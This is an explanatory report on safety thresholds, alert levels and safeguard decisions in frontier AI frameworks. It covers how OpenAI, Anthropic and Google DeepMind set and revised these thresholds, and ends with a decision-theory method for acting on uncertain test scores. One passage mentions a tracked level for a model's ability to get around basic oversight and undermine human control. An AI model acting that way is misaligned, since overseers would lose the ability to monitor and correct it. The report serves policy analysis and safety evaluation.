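# Safety thresholds and early-warning triggers in frontier AI evaluations: whether a model that passes should still get safeguards

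## What a safety threshold is and what it means to pass one

A safety threshold is a level that a developer sets before testing an AI model, and a result that reaches it changes what the developer must do. Under a typical threshold, if tests show that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer has to put stronger safeguards in place before releasing it. If tests show that it could not, the developer may release the model with its ordinary protections. Safeguards are measures that reduce harm, such as training a model to refuse some requests, filtering what users send and receive, monitoring accounts, restricting access, and guarding the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a private copy.

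Developers apply these thresholds to frontier models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines these as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models. Which models qualify therefore changes over time. Newer models have since overtaken all of the paper's examples, which were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra.

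### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specific harmful thing, or help a person do it. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the early policies in this field, describes the ideal version, though nobody could run it. Researchers would recruit determined people with moderate amounts of time and money but no relevant expertise, give them basic equipment and the model, and instruct them to produce and release a weapon. They would then compare the group's success rate with that of a control group that had everything except the model.

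Testers use substitutes for the dangerous task. One is a laboratory study in which volunteers attempt the hardest steps with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. In another, a human expert plays the part of a future model and advises beginners over chat, which shows where they get stuck and what advice helps them. Testers can then turn the transcripts into questions for real models. The cheapest substitute, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is a set of questions or tasks strictly easier than the dangerous one. A low score on such a test is much stronger evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability than a high score is that the model has it. A model that cannot answer questions about virology would make a poor adviser to someone building a weapon, but the real task also takes materials and hands-on skill that no quiz measures.

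Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a full round of such tests. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the company used multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, and exercises in which experts tried to get more out of the model than a web search would give them. For cyberattacks, it set hacking challenges at the level of an experienced professional. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the benchmark, but solved none of the 13 in the second version from end to end. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Because the threshold contains no score, the company had to judge whether the results met that definition, and it concluded that they did not.

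### The origin of if-then policies

Company rules of the form "if the model can do X, apply safeguard Y" date from 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was then named ARC Evals, introduced the concept. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes the aim as keeping protective measures ahead of a system's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. According to its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company originally committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models outpaced its safety procedures. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body,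 reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every one of its members now has a policy.

Part of the appeal was political. Karnofsky argued that people who expect dangerous capabilities very soon and people who expect them late or never can accept the same rule, because the first group thinks it will soon require safeguards and the second thinks it will require little beyond testing. A rule also gives test designers a definite question to answer and gives a company a reason to start building safeguards years before it needs them.

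Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, reduces these policies to two parts. The company states in advance the conditions under which it could be too dangerous to continue without further measures, and it commits to adding those measures, or stopping, once the conditions hold. He notes that this assumes a level of capability can stand in for a level of risk. He also reports the criticism that companies word the levels loosely. Two reasonable observers could disagree about whether a model offers "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon, and therefore about whether the rule applies.

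### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and safety floors

Developers use a proxy for risk because risk itself is hard to measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares four quantities on which a company might base a threshold, of which capability and risk matter most here.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, as Koessler and colleagues note, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At exactly that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would average one such failure per century. An AI equivalent might say that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than some number of percentage points. The Frontier Model Forum considers this the most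 direct kind of threshold and, at present, among the hardest to use. Aviation regulators have accident data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, while AI developers have little history to go on. Developers would also have to settle how much harm society should tolerate in return for the benefits, a decision that isn't theirs alone to make.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards, however likely the model is to cause harm. For example, a model might reach the threshold if it can give clear instructions for synthesising a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testers can examine an ability more easily than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and the Frontier Model Forum found that capability thresholds are the most common type in company frameworks. But these thresholds don't account for how many people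 want to misuse the ability, whether they can get access to the model, and how well the rest of society has prepared, all of which affect how dangerous the ability is.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then model how a capability could lead to harm to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level helps set the capability threshold, which is the main basis for day-to-day decisions. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues suspected that companies were skipping most of this process and asking only whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe. Ignoring how likely the catastrophe is can make a threshold too strict, and it leaves the company unable to say how much risk remains just below the threshold.

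The issue brief also describes compute thresholds and outcome-based thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used in training, such as the 10<sup>25</sup> operations above which the EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. Anyone with the training records can check it, but it misses small models that are dangerous and flags large ones that are harmless, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends it at best as a first filter. An outcome-based threshold starts from a list of intolerable outcomes and scenarios that would produce them, and testers ask whether the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

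A safety floor is a minimum score that a model must attain on a test of its good behaviour or the strength of its safeguards, much as a car must show a minimum braking force at its inspection. The worrying result is therefore a low score, rather than a high one as on a capability test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), for example, includes "launch thresholds" for child safety that the company expects its models to meet or exceed. Karnofsky's primer describes a floor for safeguards, under which a company accepts its defences only if a dedicated team of attackers has tried and failed to break them.

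### Two meanings of "pass"

In writing on AI safety, "passing" a threshold can mean either succeeding at a safety test or exceeding a danger level, and both senses are sometimes applied to the same model. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had "passed" an alert threshold for cyberattacks. An alert threshold is a level that a developer sets below a capability threshold to give early warning, and the distance between the two is the safety buffer. The announcement meant that the model had come too close to the capability threshold, though a reader who knew only the first sense would have taken it for good news. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Google used a clearer verb for a later model. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archive entry on the company's document, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro had "reached" the cyber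 alert threshold but not the critical level above it.

The verbs "clear" and "reach" avoid this problem. A model *clears* a threshold when it falls on the safe side, either below a capability threshold or above a safety floor. It *reaches* a capability threshold or an alert threshold when it falls on the dangerous side. The word "risk" can also mislead. OpenAI's 2023 policy called its levels "risk thresholds" but defined them entirely by what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues reclassify them as capability thresholds because OpenAI attached no likelihood or severity of harm to them.

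### Errors and borderline results

A test shows what a model did on one occasion, under one set of conditions. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability with better prompts, additional training, software tools or more computing time, a process called elicitation. If they do too little of it, they may clear a model that has the capability, an error called a false clearance. Skilled users may then discover the capability after release. A false alarm is the opposite error, in which testers flag a model that lacks the capability. This can happen when a model has memorised the answers to similar problems from its training data and would fail on an unfamiliar one.

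Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has applied safeguards. A model that scores higher on tests of dangerous capabilities does not always carry more residual risk. A model that reached a threshold and was released with strong safeguards could carry less than a weaker model that its developer mistakenly judged to be below the threshold and released with few safeguards.

Given these errors, an evaluation can end in three ways. Testers *rule out* a capability when they show, with stated confidence, that the model lacks it. They *establish* a capability when the evidence shows that the model has it. A result is *borderline* when the evidence shows neither. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had a borderline result in August 2025. Google DeepMind found that the model had enough technical knowledge in some weapons scenarios to reach the alert threshold, but wrote that it needed further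 study to decide whether the model had also reached the capability threshold. It released the model with additional safeguards in the meantime. Three months later, it reported that the model was below the capability threshold, based on its later analysis.

The company has a standing label for such results, "cannot rule out being at the CCL". CCL stands for critical capability level, the company's term for its main capability thresholds. A developer that applies such a label and adds matching safeguards has made a precautionary designation, meaning it treats the model as having reached the threshold because it could not show that the model had not.

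An if-then rule specifies what a developer should do when testers establish a capability, and a precautionary designation extends the rule to borderline results. Neither covers a model whose developer believes it has ruled the capability out. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the company's capability thresholds poses an acceptable level of risk for further development and deployment, because it should not have the abilities that severe harm would require. On the day of release, however, a false clearance looks the same as a true one. The framework also provides for safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, "where appropriate". Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reached neither the capability threshold for weapons nor the lower alert threshold under newly revised definitions, but Google DeepMind kept safeguards against weapons misuse in place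 as a precaution. It is an open question whether the company did more than it had to or whether any developer in its position should do the same.

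## How developers and laws set thresholds, and how they have revised them

Gemini 3 Pro cleared Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons partly because of where the company had set it. Developers set thresholds in four steps. They choose a harm to prevent, work out the minimum ability a model would need to cause it, find a proxy test for that ability, and decide which score should count as a warning. Each step takes judgement, as the case of biological weapons shows.

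### From a harm scenario to a cut-off score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable, have a plausible path to harm, and be able to cause severe harm in some scenario. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to repair. Biological and chemical weapons qualify. OpenAI decided that persuasion does not, and it moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting. Because the capability must be measurable, a danger for which nobody has a good test gets no threshold,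 however serious it is.

The next step is to find the minimum capability. Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and defines each critical level as the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. For a biological weapon, that set depends on the attacker's skill. OpenAI chose a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who wants to make a known biological or chemical agent. If it had chosen someone with no training, the threshold would be higher because the model would have to supply more knowledge.

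Developers also need a baseline for measuring how much a model helps. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. With a fixed baseline, all the help that models have added since then counts towards the threshold. If a developer compared each model only with the previous one, it might find every increase small, even after several increases had together made the novice dangerous.

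OpenAI tests the model with questions and tasks that experts have written for five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release. Some concern laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, and others check whether the model can use software to order materials. The company uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. It treats even this result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more from a model after it is released.

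OpenAI then sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test, a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. The framework gives neither the scores nor a method for choosing them. A company that set the indicative threshold at virologists' average score on the troubleshooting questions would be assuming that a model with a virologist's answers helps a novice about as much as a virologist on the phone would. That threshold would be too low and cause false alarms if novices mostly fail for lack of manual skill, or too high and cause false clearances if much weaker advice is enough for them to succeed.

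OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, weighs the score alongside other evidence, including how sound the test was. The group can also order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or an assessment by outside evaluators.

### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

A company can go through all four steps without deciding how much risk it is willing to accept. Koessler and colleagues propose starting from a tolerable level of risk and working back to a capability. This has a precedent in US nuclear regulation, where officials use limits on risk to work out which safety measures are adequate. A risk model links capability to risk by mapping how various factors combine to cause the harm. It also shows which safeguards would bring the risk back under the limit.

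A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. Analysts estimate that ten groups attempt such an attack each year and that half of them would use the model. For small probabilities, the added risk is roughly

*attempts per year × share of groups using the model × increase in each group's chance of success.*

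The largest tolerable increase in a group's chance of success is then 0.0001 ÷ (10 × 0.5), or 2 in 100,000. The capability threshold is the lowest level of ability that would raise a group's chance by that much. If filters and account checks stop nine in ten of the groups from getting useful help, the tolerable increase under the same formula is ten times larger, or 2 in 10,000.

The example also shows why the method is hard to apply. If there are really a hundred attempts a year, the threshold is ten times too lax. Also, no laboratory study could detect an improvement of 2 in 100,000, so experts would have to guess which observable ability corresponds to it.

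Koessler and colleagues list further objections to numerical limits. A company that must stay under one has an incentive to produce low estimates, and someone has to decide how much the cost of safeguards should count and how to treat uncertainty. But a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself afterwards that the risk it found is acceptable. It also lets the company spend its safety budget consistently across dangers, and it does not commit anyone to a particular safeguard that may turn out to be wrong.

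On balance, they would use risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them, and they think regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits on risk. One of their examples, British nuclear regulation, has a middle range between acceptable and unacceptable risk, which AI frameworks mostly lack. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

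### The frameworks in force

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have two levels for biological weapons, but they divide them differently. OpenAI's High level covers capabilities that significantly increase an existing risk, while its Critical level covers those that create a new kind of threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July, separates known kinds of weapon from novel ones. Google DeepMind divides its levels by the scale of harm, with Critical Capability Levels for severe harm and Tracked Capability Levels, added in version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, for significant but not severe harm.

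| Developer | Lower biological threshold | Upper biological threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for a novice in creating a known threat | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model can complete the whole engineering cycle without people |
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree in making and using a weapon with catastrophic potential | The model can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon |
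| Google DeepMind | Tracked: help for actors with low to medium resources that creates a material risk of significant harm | Critical: help for the same actors that adds expected harm on a severe scale |

A model that gave novices decisive help with a known pathogen could reach Google DeepMind's upper level but only the lower level at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Google DeepMind's Tracked levels mark dangers that are less severe than those at its Critical levels but still need their own safeguards. They are separate from its alert thresholds, which warn that a model is approaching a Critical level. The company assesses residual risk at both Tracked and Critical levels, but it requires a safety case, an argument that outsiders could examine for why the risk is acceptable, only at Critical levels. It has also set a Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to get around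 basic oversight and understand the setting in which it is running. A model reaches this level when the company "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control, so a borderline result is enough.

The companies differ more over models that speed up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation, or models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. OpenAI sets its Critical level at a fivefold acceleration lasting several months, or an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lower of Google DeepMind's two research levels requires progress to accelerate "substantially" from historical rates, a term the company does not quantify.

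#### A model that reaches no level

If a model's automated test scores are below the set levels, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has neither High nor Critical capability and "recommend no further action". In the corresponding case, Google DeepMind says the model "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was slightly stricter. It let the company deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a result just below a threshold would not have been enough.

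Anthropic now requires itself to publish a Risk Report every few months that covers all of its deployed models, whether or not they reach a threshold. In it, the company explains why it thinks the models' benefits justify their risks. Anthropic also plans to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons.

#### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decisions. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group's participation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to accept residual risk to "the appropriate governance function", without naming a committee or an officer.

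Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the company's chief science officer, chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over large advances in capability, according to the blogger thezvi's analysis, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Trust is outside the company's management and elects some of the board. Anthropic (2026) reports in its public record of changes to the policy that since April the Trust has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and that it approves the reviewers.

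In each case the company that wants to release the model also judges whether the model has reached the threshold. It is often unclear how much confidence the company needs. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 text better than the previous version, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance OpenAI requires. It argued that the framework therefore doesn't commit the company to much.

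### Revisions as models came near

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023, including five times in 2026. The earliest problem was with the original policy's sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin around the thresholds meant to let testers detect a dangerous capability before a larger model had it. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer and could not confidently predict one with its techniques. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation methods. The company extended the time between evaluations from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush.

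In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the upper was the ability to accelerate AI development dramatically. By 10 February 2026, it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but it wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

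#### Anthropic's version 3.0

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's post explaining the change, described the if-then commitment as the principle of the original policy. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), an Italian report on the new version, Anthropic said that several models had come close to thresholds and that it could not establish whether they had crossed them. In biology, the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a clear threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but results that experts could interpret either way did not persuade them.

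Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations keep the if-then form, in which a developer that reaches a threshold should make a strong argument that its models won't cause the harm in question. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations alone. It also stopped specifying in advance which tests would show that a model had reached a threshold, saying it could not yet do so in detail, and it acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of what counts as a strong argument. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would not stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one.

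#### The research and novel-weapons thresholds

Version 3.0 described the new research threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Within weeks, readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of improvement in capabilities. Its policy now includes an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

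The distinction matters because doubling research effort may not double progress if, for example, computing power runs short or the remaining problems are harder. A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity well before it doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic chose the reading based on the rate of progress, which its models would probably reach later. It described the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. The threshold also covers a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic relied on such an expectation when it declared the threshold met in November.

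Version 3.3, on 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". In March 2025 the company had in mind models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The current wording concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. To reach the threshold, a model must let the team do all the work, from design to dissemination, that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. The weapon must be one whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The model's help is compared with what the team could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This is much more specific than "substantially help", so evaluators have a definite question to answer. The threshold is also hard to reach, since a model that helped with most stages but not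 all could stay below it.

#### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI's framework originally had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In April 2025 the company dropped the bottom two, saying they had played no part in how it ran the process. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, grants that OpenAI was always going to release models at those levels, but objects that the full scale helped people think about how dangerous a model was, which is harder with only the top two levels.

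The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company wrote at the time that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it did. On 18 August 2026 it announced that a rewrite was under way. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that this was because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) identified the model as Astra and the threshold as the one for cyberattacks.

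Two weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. It described the safeguards OpenAI now required but still linked to the 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI had therefore designated its first Critical model before publishing the rewritten rules for such models.

#### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind's latest revision, version 3.1, is more cautious than the previous one. It added the Tracked levels below the Critical ones, so some models that would previously have reached no level now need safeguards. It also raised the recommended security for models at the Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, to protect them better against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

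### The charge that developers moved the goalposts

The most detailed criticism concerns Anthropic's version 3.0. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in April 2026, thezvi argued that the company had broken important promises that people had relied on. Some had made decisions believing that Anthropic would not train dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to thezvi, the company deserves credit for announcing the change before it broke the old rule, but has made future agreements harder to reach, both between companies and between companies and governments. In a second post, on the policy's details, thezvi concluded that the new version was a plan Anthropic could change at any time, and that readers now had to rely on trust. TuttoTech reports a related worry among observers, that risk could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

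Anthropic mainly replies that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, made the same argument to the press. Holden Karnofsky, who made the case for if-then commitments in 2024, also supported the change. According to thezvi, Karnofsky now considers specific commitments a mistaken strategy and prefers ambitious public goals. Anthropic also says it always described the policy as a living document.

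The argument about competition supports giving up a unilateral pause, but it would apply equally if the tests worked perfectly. Anthropic also concedes that it has not yet faced the situation it describes, in which it pauses while less careful rivals continue. The difficulty of interpreting the tests is a separate and weaker reason to drop the commitment, because a company that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold could assume that it has, or lower the threshold to a level it can measure. Anthropic did something like this in February, when it published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 although it had judged the model to be below the threshold that would have required one.

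The later edits are harder to judge from outside. A developer that learns from its tests ought to correct a badly worded threshold, and will usually do so when a model is close to crossing it, because that is when the wording starts to matter. But a company that wanted to keep its model below the threshold might also change the wording then. Outsiders could distinguish these motives if the developer published whether its latest models would have crossed the threshold under the old wording and under the new.

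### What the law requires

Thresholds began as voluntary commitments, but regulators in the European Union and the United States now expect the largest developers to put their methods in writing. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), the document serves as OpenAI's account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It is also the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. thezvi notes that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also writes the idea of a company framework into law.

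SB 53 defines a catastrophe much more broadly than OpenAI and Anthropic do in their own frameworks. OpenAI's compliance document matches the law's figures, covering the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. In its own framework, OpenAI sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and the company addresses SB 53's definition in a separate document.

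OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons hardly changed when its limit on harm fell, although a lower limit would produce a lower capability threshold under the method that Koessler and colleagues propose. The second of the three tiers in OpenAI's compliance document repeats the definition of High almost word for word, and the third repeats the definition of Critical. Helping a novice make a known agent may be the minimum capability needed to cause 50 deaths as well as 5,000. Or OpenAI may have placed its existing levels under a new definition of harm. The document contains no calculation that would show which explanation is right.

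OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 but brought the subject back a year later, when its compliance document listed "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks. The company calls its work on this risk exploratory and has not defined any tiers for it. It expects monitoring after release to help more than testing before release.

The AI Act's provision on codes of practice, as Koessler and colleagues quote it, requires measures that are proportionate to the risks and take account of "their severity and probability". They suggested in 2024 that risk thresholds could meet this requirement. OpenAI now says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But its tiers still describe what a model can do, and it has not published a probability of harm that it would refuse to accept.

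OpenAI also commits to leaving "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not say how large they should be. Its only example is its decision to treat models as having reached a threshold, as a precaution, when it could not rule that out. Such a margin depends on how much doubt the company is willing to admit. Two developers with the same test results could therefore apply it differently, and a regulator would have no number to use in correcting either one.

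For every model it accepts, OpenAI also records why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning, whether the model stays in the lowest tier or reaches a higher one and gets stronger safeguards. For example, if users find a better way to draw out a model's abilities, the company may have to reconsider a decision it based on a good test result.

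## The decision theory of an uncertain test score

OpenAI has promised safety margins without giving their size, so a regulator who wanted to check them would need a way to calculate one. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a method that uses a test score, an estimate of how far the score could be wrong, and a judgement about how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

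A fixed cut-off does not remove the uncertainty. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a study of how factories approve their production processes, explains that the score depends on which items testers sample, so the verdict depends partly on chance. Suppose a model would solve exactly half of all possible tasks of some kind. If testers give it a random 40 of them and set the cut-off at 20, it will score below 20 in about 44% of test runs.

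### When to act

Let *p* be the probability, given the test result, that the model has the dangerous capability. A developer that applies safeguards to a model without the capability bears a needless cost, *C*, which includes the price of the safeguards, the legitimate requests they block and any delay. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) adds that overly strict tests can erode people's trust, making them less attentive when a real danger appears. A developer that leaves safeguards off a model with the capability causes a loss, *L*, which is the harm the safeguards would have prevented.

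The expected cost of applying safeguards is (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected cost of going without them is *p* × *L*. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should act when *p* is above 50%. This threshold falls as a false clearance becomes worse relative to the other mistake.

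Doctors have known this rule since the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's original version, in which a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the harm of treating someone who does not. With *L* for *B* and *C* for *H*, this is the same formula. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

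### A model that solves 17 tasks out of 40

A developer might set a capability threshold at a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks. If its new model solves 17 of 40, or 42.5%, it falls below the threshold and passes.

The standard error of this score is √(0.425 × 0.575 / 40), or about 7.8 percentage points. It measures how far a score from 40 tasks typically falls from the model's true rate, the rate it would show on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. The threshold is 7.5 points above the score, slightly less than one standard error. If the developer also considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before the test (a flat prior), the probability distribution for the true rate after the test is roughly a normal curve centred on 42.5%. About 17% of that curve lies above the threshold, so *p* is about 17%.

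If a false clearance would be 20 times as bad as needless safeguards, safeguards are justified when the probability that the clearance is false exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. Here that probability is 17%, so the developer should apply safeguards even though the model cleared the threshold. The expected loss is 0.17 × 20*C*, or 3.4*C*, without safeguards and 0.83*C* with them, where *C* is the loss from needless safeguards.

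The same calculation for lower scores shows that action is justified from 15 out of 40. A score of 15 gives a *p* of about 5%, just over the level that justifies action, and 14 gives about 2%. With the line at 15, a model whose true rate is exactly 50% scores below the line in about 4% of test runs, compared with 44% with the line at 20.

### What more testing buys

Suppose the developer had set 160 tasks and the model had solved 68, which is also 42.5%. Four times as many tasks halve the standard error, to 3.9 points. The threshold is now nearly two standard errors away, *p* falls to about 2.7%, and the model no longer needs safeguards under the rule. At this success rate, the safeguards decision changes at roughly 125 tasks.

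The developer can also work out whether the extra tasks are worth running. After the score of 17 out of 40, the best available choice has an expected cost of 0.83*C*, so even a perfect test could save no more than that. Running 120 more tasks would give the developer a slightly better than even chance of dropping the safeguards. After accounting for the risk of a misleading result from the larger test, the expected saving is about 0.4*C*. If the tasks would cost more than this in staff time and delay, the developer should apply the safeguards and stop testing.

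A test has value only if its result might change the decision, a point *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes about tests on patients. If the model had solved 2 of the 40 tasks, or 35, running another 120 of the same kind would almost certainly not have changed the decision.

Before running the larger test, a developer can apply safeguards based on the first result and keep testing, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developer can remove the safeguards later if the evidence allows.

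Better tasks can also help. Gekker and colleagues warn that a developer learns little from many poor tests or from a single good one. They recommend tasks with several checkpoints, because under pass-or-fail scoring a model that gets nine-tenths of the way through an attack scores zero, the same as one that never starts. They also want some tasks to overlap, so that testers can tell whether a model was lucky or unlucky on one of them.

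### Allowing for weak elicitation and for progress

The calculation so far accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that testers got as much out of the model as an attacker would, and that the model will not improve after the test. A larger sample would not correct an error in either assumption.

Developers already make some allowance for progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that developers cannot run evaluations constantly. They therefore set a safety buffer, measured in months or in "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computation.

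In the example, suppose the developer adds 10 points for weak elicitation and 6 for progress before the next test. A model that will reach a 50% success rate in an attacker's hands before that test would now score about 34%, so the question is whether the model's rate under test conditions exceeds 34%. For the model that solved 17 of 40, *p* rises from 17% to about 86%. For the one that solved 68 of 160, it rises from 2.7% to over 98%. The change is greater for the second model because the larger sample gives a more precise estimate, which makes it more certain that the rate is between 34% and 50%.

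With these allowances, action starts at a score of 10 out of 40, where *p* is about 9%, compared with about 4% at 9 out of 40. This lower line produces many false alarms. A model that would solve 25% of tasks in testing lacks the capability even after the developer adds 16 points, yet it would score 10 or more in about 56% of test runs. It would reach the earlier line of 15 in only about 5%. But a model that would solve 34%, which puts it on the threshold once the allowances are added, would score below the line of 15 in about 62% of runs and below the line of 10 in about 8%.

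More testing makes the 25% model set off the alert less often. With 160 tasks and the same allowances, action starts at a score of 45, or 28%, and the model reaches that score in about one run in five.

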